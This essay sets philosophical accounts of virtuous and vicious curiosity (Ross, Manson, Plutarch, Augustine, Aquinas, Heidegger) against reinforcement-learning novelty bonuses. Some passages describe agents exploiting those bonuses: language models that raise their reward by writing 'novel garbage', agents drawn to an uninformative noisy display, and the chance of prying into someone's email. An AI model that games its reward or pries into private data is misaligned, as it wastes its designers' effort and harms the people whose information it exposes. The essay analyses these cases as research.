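# Virtuous and Vicious Curiosity, and Why Novelty Bonuses Ignore Significance

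## What are novelty bonuses, and why ask whether curiosity is good or bad?

Philosophers who study good and bad thinking ask when curiosity, the desire to find things out, is a virtue and when it is a fault. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its researchers call a program "curious" when it earns a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for observations that are new or surprising to it.

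*Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* (2012), by the philosopher Neil Manson, gives two examples of the kind of curiosity that worries philosophers. Mary, a gifted scientist, wants to understand colour vision but spends most of her waking hours reading celebrity magazines. Tom hates his neighbour Jerry, breaks into Jerry's house, reads his diary and learns that he has cancer. Most people would say that Mary is wasting her gifts and that Tom has done something much worse. A program with a novelty bonus is rewarded according to how unfamiliar an observation is. If a page of celebrity gossip, a page of the diary and the result of a new experiment on colour vision are equally unfamiliar, the program gets the same bonus for each.

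### Agents, rewards and the usual sum

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot's controller, or a language model that can run searches. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation (such as a camera image or a page of text), and the agent updates its internal state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns this state into the next action. Each step also has a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Training has no other measure of success, so if the rewards don't in some way capture something the designer cares about, the policy will reflect it only by luck.

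An extrinsic reward is payment for doing the set task, such as a point for winning a game. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer has to translate an abstract goal into numbers to get one. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, for instance from its record of what it has already seen or from the errors in its predictions. Novelty bonuses are intrinsic rewards, and the usual recipe simply adds them on:

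total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

Here β (beta) is a weight of zero or more. At zero, the agent learns from the task alone. Most research has focused on the last term, the intrinsic reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that the methods differ mainly in how they define this reward, with some rewarding situations the agent has not met before and others rewarding outcomes it predicted badly. Designers typically fix the weight in advance and tune it by hand, although *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its value can strongly affect what the agent learns. Some shrink the weight during training because, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a bonus that never fades may pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task.

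### Why engineers add a bonus

Designers use novelty bonuses, even though they can distort the result, because task rewards are often too rare to learn from. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward. The reward is zero for almost every situation and action, so the agent can't tell which of its attempts came close. The simplest remedy is to have the agent act at random some of the time until it happens to succeed. But if a task gives a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts.

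In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) gives the example of an engineer who wants a humanoid robot to learn to push a ball forward as fast as possible. The reward is proportional to the ball's speed, so it is zero when the ball does not move. The ball is out of reach, and to move it the robot must push a joystick that steers a toy crane, which can knock the ball. Most random sequences of motor commands do not even make the robot's arm touch the joystick, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from.

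In the alternative Oudeyer describes, the robot set its own goals, such as moving its hand in some direction or pushing a joystick along some path, and spent its time on those where it was making the most progress. It played with its hand, which led it to the joystick, which led it to the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball. It chose goals without regard to how much each would help with the ball. A robot that practised only what looked relevant to the ball would have been stuck, since it couldn't tell at the start what was relevant. This scheme is more elaborate than a simple bonus for novelty, but Oudeyer puts it in the same family as the exploration bonuses that researchers have proposed since 1978, and the same lesson applies to them.

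He makes the same point about a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. Moving closer to the box only brings the baby to the foot of the cupboard with an arm stretched out. The baby does better to forget the sweets and play for a few months, learning to walk, push chairs and climb. This is a serious argument for a reward that ignores what matters to the task, and anyone who proposes putting significance back in has to answer it.

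Novelty bonuses now appear in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one to answer questions by searching a collection of paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two with the facts needed for the answer and eight distractors. The task reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One version of the training added a weighted bonus of 0.1, whether or not the answer was correct, whenever an attempt retrieved a set of paragraph titles that was new in the current batch. The bonus did not depend on what the paragraphs contained, so an attempt that retrieved two distractors got the same 0.1 as one that retrieved the two useful paragraphs, provided each combination was new.

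Even reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about whether to call such a system "curious". Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would reserve the word for systems that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions for the improvement they expect, and retain what they learn. Many language-model methods called curious don't meet these criteria because they only reward the model for varying its own output. But a system could meet them all while investigating something of no interest to anyone. For open-ended work, Amayuelas and colleagues also require the agent to come up with what to investigate, and they list the choice of what is worth predicting among the unsolved problems.

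### States, traits, virtues and vices

Ross's *The Virtue of Curiosity* separates two meanings of "curious." Curiosity as a state is a passing experience, as when you wonder who wrote a song, look it up, and stop wondering. Curiosity as a trait is a lasting disposition to have such experiences. A person can be in the state without having the trait, just as a calm person can lose their temper once.

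Only the trait of curiosity can be a virtue, because on Aristotle's account, which Ross adopts, a virtue is an enduring disposition rather than a passing episode. People acquire it partly through their own effort and choices, and it is an excellence that merits praise. Aristotle also placed each virtue between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. In Ross's example, conscientiousness lies between fussiness and carelessness.

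Ross argues that the virtue of curiosity takes more than being curious often. An irascible person may simply be someone who gets angry a lot, but a virtue requires the person to regulate the response, and part of regulating curiosity is directing it at suitable objects. An obsession with football transfers does not earn the admiration that the same degree of curiosity about a fundamental question of science would. A novelty bonus on its own would roughly encourage the trait that Ross says falls short of virtue, because it would reward a lot of information-seeking without regulating its subject.

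It is less settled what to call the bad cases. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies (2023), in *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, accept that too little desire for knowledge makes a person lazy and small-minded, and that too much seems to produce the nosy gossip, or the mad scientist who endangers others to learn more. But they doubt that curiosity itself is ever the vice. In their view, someone who digs into another person's life to ridicule them shows malevolence, which the curiosity merely serves. Someone who keeps asking people with foreign accents where they are from may only be naive, or out of practice at asking tactfully. Showing that curiosity is not virtuous therefore does not show that it is vicious. The same holds for software, if either term applies to software at all.

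Philosophers also disagree about what kind of quality an intellectual virtue is. Virtue epistemology explains good thinking through the qualities of the thinker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes two schools. Virtue reliabilists, among them Ernest Sosa and John Greco, count faculties such as perception and memory as virtues. Good eyesight qualifies because it dependably gives its owner true beliefs. Virtue responsibilists, such as Linda Zagzebski and Lorraine Code, use the term for cultivated character traits like open-mindedness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* lists inquisitiveness among these traits, and Ross places his own account of curiosity in this camp. Critics find the split artificial, arguing that memory and open-mindedness both help people think well and that a complete theory of knowledge probably needs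 both.

The split between reliabilists and responsibilists does matter for machines, however. Sosa's way of assessing performances applies to anything with an aim, intended or not, and one of his examples is a heartbeat. There is no obvious reason a reliabilist couldn't assess a search program the same way. A responsibilist will want to know about the program's motives and how it acquired its character, but it is far from clear that it has either.

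### What exactly is the problem?

A novelty bonus is a number that depends on what the agent has observed so far and, in some versions, on how well it predicted what came next. Two observations that are alike in these respects earn the same bonus, whatever they are about. Standard bonuses don't account for significance, meaning how much an answer matters for action or for understanding. Murphy mentions recent exceptions in which a language model proposes goals that people would plausibly find useful, which serves as a rough substitute for significance.

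Whether an agent with such a bonus will chase gossip or read diaries depends partly on its environment. Oudeyer's robot ended up at the ball because the hand, the joystick, the crane and the ball were physically connected, so that play with one led to the next. In a game where every new screen is further along the route to the end, novelty and progress mostly coincide, but in other environments an agent can seek novelty without making progress. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. The agent can inspect the machine at the start and learn which, or it can keep a display running that shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The display teaches it nothing about the machine, but several well-known intrinsic rewards are highest for an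 agent that skips the inspection. Prying means seeking information that others have a legitimate interest in keeping from the seeker. An agent in a maze has no opportunity to pry, whereas an agent with access to somebody's email does.

The effect of a novelty bonus also depends on the other rewards. Zhai and colleagues gave their bonus at most once per attempt, so a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1 or outscore a correct one. Had they given 0.2 for every new paragraph, with no limit on searches, an attempt that read six of the ten paragraphs and got the answer wrong would have earned 1.2 and beaten a correct answer that read none. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, had a similar problem when they trained language models on mathematics problems with a bonus for unfamiliar solutions. When they gave the bonus on every attempt, training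 became unstable, because a model could raise its reward by writing what they call "novel garbage". They then gave it only for solutions that reached the correct answer, which guarantees that any correct solution outscores any incorrect one, however large the bonus's weight. The bonus still contained no term for significance. The task reward served that purpose, which was possible because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Few questions outside mathematics and programming are so easy to check.

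In these cases, whether curiosity is bad depends on more than what the person learns. Manson does not think that reading about celebrities is wrong in itself. Mary is at fault because of what the magazines displace, and he would see little to object to if she read them in her spare time to relax. Whether Tom acts wrongly depends on his purpose and means. If he tries to read Jerry's emails from his loft and fails, he has still acted wrongly, even though he learned nothing. If a gossipy neighbour tells him unasked that Jerry has cancer, he has done no wrong. A police officer who reads the same diary while investigating a murder is arguably justified. A bonus that depends only on how new an observation is would be the same for Tom the burglar and the officer, and it would be zero for Tom's failed attempt to read the emails if the screen showed nothing new.

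So the complaint that a bonus leads to bad information-seeking could mean that the agent wastes effort, harms someone, or has a character flaw. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. An experimenter can measure wasted effort by comparing what the agent learned with what it could have learned. The harm to Jerry is the same whether a neighbour or a program opens the diary. A character flaw is harder to establish, because a trained policy would have to be capable of having a character at all.

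## What makes curiosity a virtue?

Ross argues that being frequently curious is not enough for the virtue, because a virtue has to regulate a person's curiosity. Unregulated curiosity can be excessive or repeatedly directed at the wrong things, and even when it is neither, it may not be excellent.

He works out what good regulation involves by collecting ordinary ways in which curiosity goes wrong and asking what a better inquirer would do in each case. He concludes that a virtuously curious person is discerning about what to ask, exacting about what counts as an answer, and timely in pursuing it. The person must also have the right motive.

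### Which questions, how far, and when

An obsession with football transfers fails the requirement of discernment. People can also fail it by caring too little. Ross doesn't require curiosity about everything, but he doubts that someone who never wonders about nature, the sciences, philosophy, art or history can be intellectually excellent. He accepts that this view is mildly elitist but finds it plausible. He has no objection to an occasional interest in sport, because he is judging the overall pattern of someone's curiosity. He also thinks that being curious about serious subjects isn't enough. A student who learns the dates of great events but never wonders about their causes is asking only basic questions about a serious subject.

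Exactingness concerns when to stop inquiring. Suppose a student wonders why Weimar Germany suffered hyperinflation after the First World War, and a reliable source replies that its government adopted imprudent economic policies. The answer is true but doesn't explain what was distinctive about the episode. Someone who regularly stops there will learn facts useful for quizzes but understand little. The opposite fault is to pursue details too small to explain anything. Exacting people also persist through reasonable difficulties, but not indefinitely. Ross's example of misplaced persistence is someone who spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine despite overwhelming evidence that it is impossible.

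A person can pursue a good question to the right depth but at the wrong time. The clearest case is when curiosity about one thing interrupts a valuable inquiry into another. Gossip and football scores often do this, but serious ideas can too. Ross mentions the academic whose curiosity about novel ideas keeps them from ever finishing a rigorous piece of research. Each of those ideas might be worth pursuing, so choosing worthwhile questions one at a time is not enough for virtuous curiosity.

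Curiosity that damages the rest of someone's life is harder to judge. Ross leaves open whether neglecting one's friends for a research problem is an intellectual fault or only a moral one. Baehr (2023), in *Educating for Intellectual Virtues*, describes a scientist whose desire for knowledge makes him open, rigorous and careful in his work, but who is systematically cold towards his family and colleagues. Baehr thinks such a person can have a fairly high degree of intellectual virtue without much moral virtue.

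Ross offers one explanation for all three demands. Curiosity's role is to get people to inquire, and people have limited time and energy. Some inquiries are more "fertile" than others, meaning they lead to more knowledge or understanding. A virtuously curious person tends to be curious where it will substantially improve their grasp of things, rather than just add scattered, inconsequential facts.

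### The motive

Clement, a scientist in one of Ross's examples, meets all three demands. He reliably becomes curious about the latest scientific controversies and looks into them. But he cultivated this habit because he wants recognition, influence and victory over his rivals. When a rival explains a puzzling phenomenon, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in knowing the answer. Ross denies that Clement has the virtue, since his interest in knowledge depends on his desire for acclaim.

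Thomas Hobbes claimed that the desires for riches, knowledge and honour all come down to a desire for power. Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) did much to establish the character-based approach, and Ross reports her view that the same traits would be intellectual virtues even if Hobbes were right. For her, it matters that the person wants knowledge, wherever that desire comes from.

Clement's case doesn't test this disagreement cleanly, because his regret suggests that he wants to be the one who finds the answer, and Zagzebski could say that this isn't a desire for knowledge. A better test would be a scientist who took up physics out of ambition but is now delighted by a good explanation, whoever finds it. Ross could probably call her virtuous too, as long as her curiosity would now survive the loss of her ambition. Ross and Zagzebski would then disagree only about a person who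 takes real pleasure in knowledge but would lose all interest in it if that person stopped wanting power.

One could also object that Clement isn't curious. Ross agrees that wanting an answer is different from being curious. If your boss asks how many reams of paper are in the cupboard, you may want to find out without being curious. But a Bond villain who wakes up consumed by the question of whether 007 has fallen into his trap does seem curious, even though his motive is world domination. Fieldmice are curious too, and presumably have no appreciation of knowledge. So a person can be curious without having the virtue, because their motive is bad or because they have no intellectual motive at all.

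Ross thinks virtuous curiosity must be motivated by a non-instrumental appreciation of epistemic goods, which means valuing things like knowledge and understanding for themselves. A geologist who studies rocks only to get a job with an oil company lacks this motive. According to Ross, people can have it without first thinking about the value of knowledge, which hardly anyone does before wondering about something. Ross gives the example of Hamish, who is on a hiking holiday and begins to wonder what causes earthquakes, whether Ben Nevis is growing or shrinking, and how geologists tell rocks apart. If you asked Hamish why he cared, he might only say that he likes learning about nature or enjoys knowing why things are the way they are. Ross thinks that is enough, because these are roughly the reasons why geology is worth studying, and Hamish responds to them even though he has no theory of them.

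Another character, Miles, works through frustrating logic exercises because he believes they will be good for his mind. Ross admires this too, and thinks inquirers need it when curiosity runs out, but Miles isn't curious. Because most people have mixed motives, Ross treats the virtue as a matter of degree, without giving a threshold. He also offers no single test for the motive. One has to look at whether people can explain why they care, whether they inquire when nobody will admire them for it, and whether they would stay interested if the topic went out of fashion.

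Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, defines virtuously curious people by their motivation to gain knowledge, or some other epistemic good, that is worth having and that they lack or think they lack. Ross does not list this last condition, which explains why people who wrongly think they know an answer aren't curious about it. Watson doesn't separately require timeliness, but she does say that the motivation must be deep and stable, which seems to rule out someone who drops each subject for the next.

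She also draws on evidence from psychology that motives affect how long curiosity lasts. In the "overjustification effect", which Lepper, Greene and Nisbett identified in 1973, the offer of an external reward seems to weaken a person's existing interest. Watson expects the same effect among researchers, where a team that works only for money, promotion or reputation may lose its drive once the promotion comes through. She admits that the effects of rewards are complicated and sometimes positive. The studies she cites mostly measure persistence and achievement among students, so they give a practical reason to prefer the motive that Ross describes, but they can't show whether Clement's character is worse than Hamish's.

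### Good motive, bad judgement

Someone can love knowledge and still be curious in a way that nobody would praise. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies explain this using four components that Baehr finds in every intellectual virtue: competence, motivation, judgement and affect. For curiosity, these are skill at asking the right questions, wanting knowledge for its own sake, knowing what to pursue and when, and taking pleasure in finding out. A person who follows you home to learn where you live may have the skill, the desire to know and the pleasure, but lacks judgement.

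Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies describe good judgement as identifying a deserving goal, knowing when to pursue it, and deciding how far to go. These are nearly the same as Ross's discernment, timeliness and exactingness. But Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies also include judgement about how to find things out, which Ross's demands don't cover. As a positive example, they describe psychiatrists who ask patients how their symptoms affect their lives, and who sometimes challenge a patient's beliefs directly. Patients tend to disclose more to a doctor who seems interested. Other psychiatrists changed or avoided the subject when patients tried to talk about their psychotic symptoms.

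The question of means matters most when the inquiry itself does harm. A scientist could ask a deep question at the right time, out of pure love of knowledge, and answer it by experimenting on people without their consent. Loyola Marymount University's *Intellectual Virtues*, a guide to a teaching project that draws on Baehr's work, denies that this would be intellectually virtuous. That judgment is compatible with what Baehr says about the cold scientist, whose failings lie outside his research. Ross would probably agree that the experimenter has a serious fault but attribute it to a trait other than curiosity, because he thinks curiosity starts an inquiry and other virtues govern how it goes. Manson also assigns part of this role to a separate virtue, that of refraining from seeking some knowledge.

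Everyday language does not help here. Stewart-Rozema (2019) points out in *Careful Curiosity* that people often use one word for both the good form of curiosity and its extremes. She argues that the good form must at least not conflict with care for other people. This requires more than wanting knowledge for its own sake, and a reader who finds the experiment on non-consenting subjects vicious already accepts a similar requirement.

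### Does a curious person have to find the answers?

Zagzebski defines a virtue as involving both a good motive and "reliable success" in bringing about the end the person wants (quoted in Baehr, *Character in Epistemology*). A compassionate person, for example, wants to relieve suffering and usually manages to do it. By the same reasoning, a virtuously curious person would have to be good at getting answers.

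Ross argues against this requirement for curiosity. We judge people's curiosity before they have looked anything up, and we can admire someone's fascination with science without knowing how their inquiries will turn out. He also thinks the requirement would be redundant, because conscientiousness, impartiality and tenacity already help inquiries succeed. If a suitably curious person inquires haphazardly, the fault lies in those other traits. Some people also fail because their questions are so hard. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy was badly wrong to put the earth at the centre of the universe, yet it seems right to praise his curiosity about the heavens.

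Ross allows that none of this is conclusive. A defender of Zagzebski could answer each point, starting from the idea that we value virtues because they help us reach our goals. Early judgements may be provisional. People might call a new volunteer compassionate on her first day and change their minds if her help keeps making things worse. If other virtues supply the success, a person who has them all will be reliable, and the requirement excludes only curious people who bungle their inquiries. Ptolemy did not find the true structure of the cosmos, but if the goal is to understand more than one did before, his wrong theory can still be progress.

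The last reply keeps the requirement but makes it easier to meet, and Ross seems right that finding the correct answer is too much to ask of curiosity in particular. Baehr likewise groups curiosity with the virtues that get learning started, and carefulness and thoroughness with those that help it go well once it is under way. But Ross also expects a discerning person to be drawn to fertile questions, and someone who sincerely loved knowledge but was nearly always wrong about which questions were fertile would not be discerning. His account therefore still requires people to be fairly reliable at choosing questions, though not at answering them.

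### The case for being less choosy

It may be a mistake to want people to pick their questions so carefully. Schmitt and Lahroodi (2008), in *The Epistemic Value Of Curiosity*, treat curiosity as an appetite. Something catches a person's attention and makes them want to know about it, and this desire holds their attention there. They give three reasons why this is good for knowledge. Curiosity is tenacious, because wondering about one thing leads to wondering about related things, which deepens knowledge. It also tends, to some extent, towards subjects in which we already have a practical or intellectual interest. Most important, in their view, it is largely independent of those interests, so it broadens our knowledge by fixing our attention on things we had no prior reason to care about. Schmitt and Lahroodi note that teachers rely on this when they use puzzles, surprising connections and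 striking demonstrations to hold a class's attention.

Suppose a woman waiting for a bus notices that moss grows on only one side of a wall. She has never cared about plants, so if she pursued only questions connected with her existing interests, she would never ask why, and over a lifetime she would learn more and more about the same few subjects. Oudeyer made a similar argument in defense of the robot that learned by playing, which could not have predicted that the joystick would matter.

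Discernment does not rule out the woman's question. Schmitt and Lahroodi value independence from a person's prior interests, whereas Ross asks that the question be worth asking, and a question can be worth asking even if the person has never thought about its subject. Hamish may bring only a general liking for explanations to geology. The same liking would be enough for the woman to wonder about the moss, though perhaps not to count the bricks in the wall.

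The benefit does disappear under a stricter rule, one that required her to be satisfied that the answer mattered before she gave the moss any thought. She knows nothing about plants, so she could hardly judge. She would fall back on the subjects where she can judge, which are mostly the ones she already cares about. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies come close to this rule when they write that curious people seek knowledge they believe to be worthwhile. Watson's definition avoids this problem by requiring only that the knowledge be worthwhile, but the brick-counter would then meet that condition if the number of bricks turned out, by luck, to be important.

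A more sensible rule would require better reasons for curiosity that takes more time. Wondering about the moss takes a few seconds, so the woman needs almost no reason to do it. Reading about it for an evening should depend on whether the first few pages were interesting, and studying it for a year requires a much better reason. Ross's account is compatible with this rule, since he judges the overall pattern of a person's curiosity and allows for idle moments.

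Still, Schmitt and Lahroodi's argument also has a limit, because curiosity that follows whatever catches a person's attention broadens their knowledge only if varied things catch it. Mary, Manson's gifted scientist, presumably finds her celebrity magazines absorbing. Tenacity won't help her, because one question about a film star leads to another. Schmitt and Lahroodi explain why curiosity is useful for gaining knowledge, whereas Ross explains when it reflects well on the person who has it. Students who wonder about anything at all may learn a great deal without yet having the virtue.

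### What "worthwhile" leaves open

Every account so far relies on some notion of a question worth asking but leaves that notion largely undefined. Watson uses "worthwhile" broadly to mean valuable, relevant or significant in some sense. These qualities don't always occur together. Whether the last bus has gone is highly relevant to someone standing at the stop but will matter to nobody tomorrow, while the age of a distant galaxy has lasting significance but little bearing on most people's immediate concerns.

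Ross's notion of fertility is more specific, but he admits that it is hard to make precise. It can't be measured by counting truths, because a fan could come to know a vast number of facts about football transfers and still have learned less than by spending the same time on chemistry. Ross says that epistemologists have largely neglected the problem of measuring knowledge and understanding in a way that would explain this.

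Baehr has a similar difficulty. In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), he bases intellectual virtue on a love of epistemic goods and follows Zagzebski in taking these to be whatever gives us "cognitive contact with reality", including true belief. But a true belief about the number of grains of sand in a patch of desert is also contact with reality. Baehr notes elsewhere that his view does not commit him to calling all knowledge epistemically good, just as the moral virtues don't commit anyone to calling all pain bad. Loyola Marymount University's guide likewise says that intellectual virtues aim at "genuine" epistemic goods, and that a person curious about trivial or salacious subjects is not intellectually virtuous. Neither gives a rule for telling which goods are genuine.

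The lack of a rule matters because the same reasons can support very different interests. A football fan might say he enjoys learning why clubs pay what they do and how negotiators think. Hamish said much the same about geology. Ross could welcome the fan as a student of an unusual market, or he could insist that geology explains more about the world. The second reply requires the measure he says is missing. He can't define a worthwhile question as one that a virtuously curious person would ask, because he has already defined that person partly by the questions they choose.

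## Why was curiosity condemned, and which complaints still hold?

Ross treats gossip and aimless fact-collecting as ways of falling short of a virtue called curiosity. For many centuries, European writers more often used the word "curiosity" (in Latin, *curiositas*) for the fault itself. Their objections varied, and only some depend on beliefs about God.

### Plutarch's busybody

Plutarch's *De curiositate* (1939), a Greek essay from around AD 100 in William Helmbold's English translation, is about *polypragmosyne*, the habit of meddling in other people's business. Helmbold translates the word as "curiosity" because English has no exact equivalent. Plutarch defines it as a desire to learn the troubles of others. He doesn't object to wanting to know things in general, and one of his cures for busybodies is to give them better questions, such as where the moon's light goes when it wanes or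 why only some plants stay green all year. He says these are secrets too, but nature doesn't mind when people find them out.

Busybodies want to know what other people hide. Plutarch tells of an Egyptian who was asked what he was carrying under a wrapping and replied that he had wrapped it to keep people from knowing. Plutarch infers that busybodies must be after bad news because nobody conceals a good thing, but people also hide love letters and presents. His better evidence is that busybodies hurry a speaker through the story of a wedding but listen closely to one about an adultery, a lawsuit or a quarrel between brothers. He calls this taste malignancy, meaning joy at another's misfortune, and pairs it with envy, which is pain at another's good fortune.

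Busybodies also want the misfortune to be recent. Plutarch suggests that people who crave poisonings and ruined families should read history, which has plenty of both and won't upset anyone they know. But he admits that busybodies have little interest in old calamities and want "hot and fresh" ones. They keep running to the market and the harbour for news, and are annoyed when there is none.

Plutarch accepts that doctors ask about private troubles, because patients send for them and the questions help to cure the patient. He objects to busybodies, who come uninvited and then tell everyone what they have found. Busybodies also often miss news that everybody else hears openly, because people change the subject when one walks in.

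To break the habit, Plutarch recommends practising on small things, such as walking past tombs without reading the inscriptions, not glancing through open doors, and waiting a while before opening a letter. He thinks the inscriptions are useless, but his main objection is that reading them gradually trains people to look into matters that don't concern them. He supports this with comparisons, such as hunters who stop young hounds from following every scent, but offers little evidence. The claim is also in tension with his advice to direct curiosity towards history. He warns elsewhere in the essay that feeding curiosity on permitted material can make it too strong to control, and reading about ancient poisonings seems to be a good example.

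### Augustine and Aquinas on the desire to know

In Book X of *The Confessions of St. Augustin*, the Christian bishop Augustine (354–430) describes curiosity as a temptation disguised as knowledge and learning. People seeking pleasure look for beautiful sights and sweet sounds, he says, but out of curiosity they will seek the opposite just to find out what it is like, as when they go to stare at a corpse. He calls curiosity the lust of the eyes because sight is the main sense we use to learn about things, though he means the other senses too.

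Augustine's complaint covers some of the questions that Plutarch recommended. *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* quotes a passage in which Augustine groups the search for nature's hidden powers with magic and the demand for miracles. He says that such knowledge does us no good and that people want it "only for the sake of knowing". This motive is close to the one Ross requires for virtuous curiosity. Ross would therefore approve of Hamish, the hiker who wonders about earthquakes because he likes to understand nature, while Augustine would consider his curiosity sinful.

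Their disagreement comes down to whether knowledge has to serve some further end. Augustine thought it should lead towards God, but a person who doesn't believe this has no obvious reason to demand that geology serve any further end. A more modest version of his point still holds, which is that wanting to know something does not by itself justify trying to find it out. Ross would accept that, since he requires good questions as well as a good motive.

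Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, was more discriminating. In his *Summa Theologiae* he contrasts curiositas with a virtue, studiositas (translated as *Studiousness* on aquinas.cc). People naturally desire knowledge, as they do food and sex, and need to moderate each desire. But learning is hard work, so the body also inclines them to avoid it. Studiositas therefore both restrains the desire to know and overcomes laziness. Aquinas considers restraint more essential, because the desire bears directly on knowledge while laziness is only an obstacle to it.

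In New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, Aquinas argues that curiosity can be a vice even though knowledge is good, because knowing a truth and pursuing it must be judged separately. Knowing is good in itself and becomes bad only through some result, such as pride. The pursuit can go wrong in more ways. People may study to feel superior or to commit a sin. They may neglect the study they owe, as when a priest reads stage plays instead of the gospels, or learn from a forbidden teacher, as when someone asks demons about the future. They may also study the created world without relating what they learn to God, which Aquinas considers the proper purpose of such knowledge, or attempt questions beyond their ability and so fall into error.

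Aquinas judges inquiry into other people mainly by its purpose. He thinks it praiseworthy to observe your neighbours to learn from their good deeds, or to correct them if charity and your position call for it. He thinks it sinful to look for their faults to despise them or run them down, or merely to disturb them. He also calls the study of philosophy lawful and commendable.

### Heidegger on craving the new

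The German philosopher Martin Heidegger criticised curiosity without calling it a sin. McMullin (2025), in *Curiouser and Curiouser*, reconstructs his view from *Being and Time* (1927) and several of his other works. The German word for curiosity, *Neugier*, means a craving for the new. Heidegger thinks that people with this craving want to see a thing only in order to have seen it, then immediately look for the next. They are indifferent to the thing itself, so something else could replace it tomorrow and matter to them just as little.

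If this is right, such people will rarely understand anything, because understanding usually requires spending time with one subject. McMullin adds that they lose the ability to stay with a line of inquiry long enough to reach the truth. Heidegger thinks that what is genuinely new comes from going back to something old, so he doesn't object to novelty as such. A person who rereads the same poem every year may discover more in it than someone who skims a different poem each day.

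Heidegger also thinks people seek out spectacles to avoid thinking about what to do with a finite life, which nothing settles in advance. Other people's scandals and failures are especially useful for this because they make the onlooker feel strong by comparison. Plutarch had said something similar about people who pry into their neighbours' affairs because they can't bear to look at their own. Heidegger's theory is harder to accept than his description, since a nurse who flicks through the headlines after a night shift may simply be tired. One can agree that the headlines teach her little without agreeing that she is running away from herself.

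Heidegger's description seems to contradict Schmitt and Lahroodi, who hold that curiosity is tenacious and that one question leads to related ones. They may have different desires in mind. Someone who wonders why moss grows on only one side of a wall wants an answer, whereas someone who just wants to see something new will be satisfied by any unfamiliar sight and lose interest once it becomes familiar. McMullin thinks that not all curiosity is of the second kind, and that it can be a virtue in people who are patient, accept the limits of what they can know or control, and have the courage to look at what frightens them.

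### Which charges need religious premises?

Between them, these writers condemn curiosity as trivial, restless, and prying, and as a desire for knowledge that is forbidden or too difficult.

The charge of triviality is partly religious. If knowledge of God ranks above all other knowledge, then studying beetles for their own sake puts a lesser thing in place of a greater one. An atheist has no reason to accept this ranking. But the priest who reads stage plays has also neglected his job, and one could say the same of a surgeon who reads novels when she should be learning a new procedure. Augustine's complaint about distraction doesn't depend on religion either, since anyone can be drawn away from serious thought. He had stopped going to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but he confesses that coming across such a chase in the country may still distract him.

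The complaints that curiosity is restless and that it leads to prying don't depend on religious premises. Heidegger criticises restless curiosity without one. Plutarch objects to the harm and annoyance that busybodies cause, and Aquinas's judgement on people who look for faults in order to run their neighbours down is just as plausible to an unbeliever.

The objection that some knowledge is forbidden depends most on religion. Eve eats from the tree of knowledge although God has told her not to. The early Christian writer Tertullian thought it a vice to seek knowledge of God by any route other than Christianity. In such cases the fault is disobedience, which requires an authority entitled to forbid. People who don't recognise the authority need another reason to condemn the inquiry. Sometimes there is one, as when a court seals the records of a child's case and looking into them is wrong because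 of the child's interests.

Aquinas argues on secular grounds that people should avoid questions that are too difficult for them, because they easily fall into error. This is a weak reason. A student who takes on a problem far above her level will probably fail to solve it, but she will be misled only if she mistakes her guesses for answers. And nobody would get better at hard questions by attempting only the ones they could already handle. A better reason for caution is that some inquiries are dangerous. Plutarch compares people who pry into the secrets of rulers to a man who tastes aconite, a poison, to learn its properties.

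### Manson's secular reconstruction

Manson calls the virtue of refraining from seeking some knowledge "epistemic restraint". He thinks philosophers who study intellectual virtue have neglected it because they ask only which traits help people gain knowledge, and restraint often leaves people knowing less. To explain when restraint is called for without appealing to theology, he distinguishes an inquiry's content (what the person is trying to find out), its process (how they try to find it out), its purpose (what the answer is for) and its social context.

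Suppose a man swallows a little of some substance to find out whether it is poisonous, and becomes horribly ill. The fault lies in how he sought the knowledge, since he would have been just as ill if he had swallowed the substance by accident, and he could have looked the answer up safely in a reference book. Manson makes a similar point about rubbernecking, when drivers slow down to stare at a road accident. Rubbernecking increases the risk of another crash and delays everyone behind. In his example, a driver glimpses the face of a dead child and is haunted by it for days. Reading about the death in the evening paper would have taught him the same fact without the same distress.

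An inquiry can be wrong because of its purpose, even if its content and process are innocent. Manson imagines two chemists, Brad and Tina, who use the same harmless methods to find out whether a certain substance causes pain. Tina hopes to treat bowel cancer and is worried about side effects. Only Brad is at fault, because he is doing the research for a brutal security service that wants a way to torture people without leaving marks.

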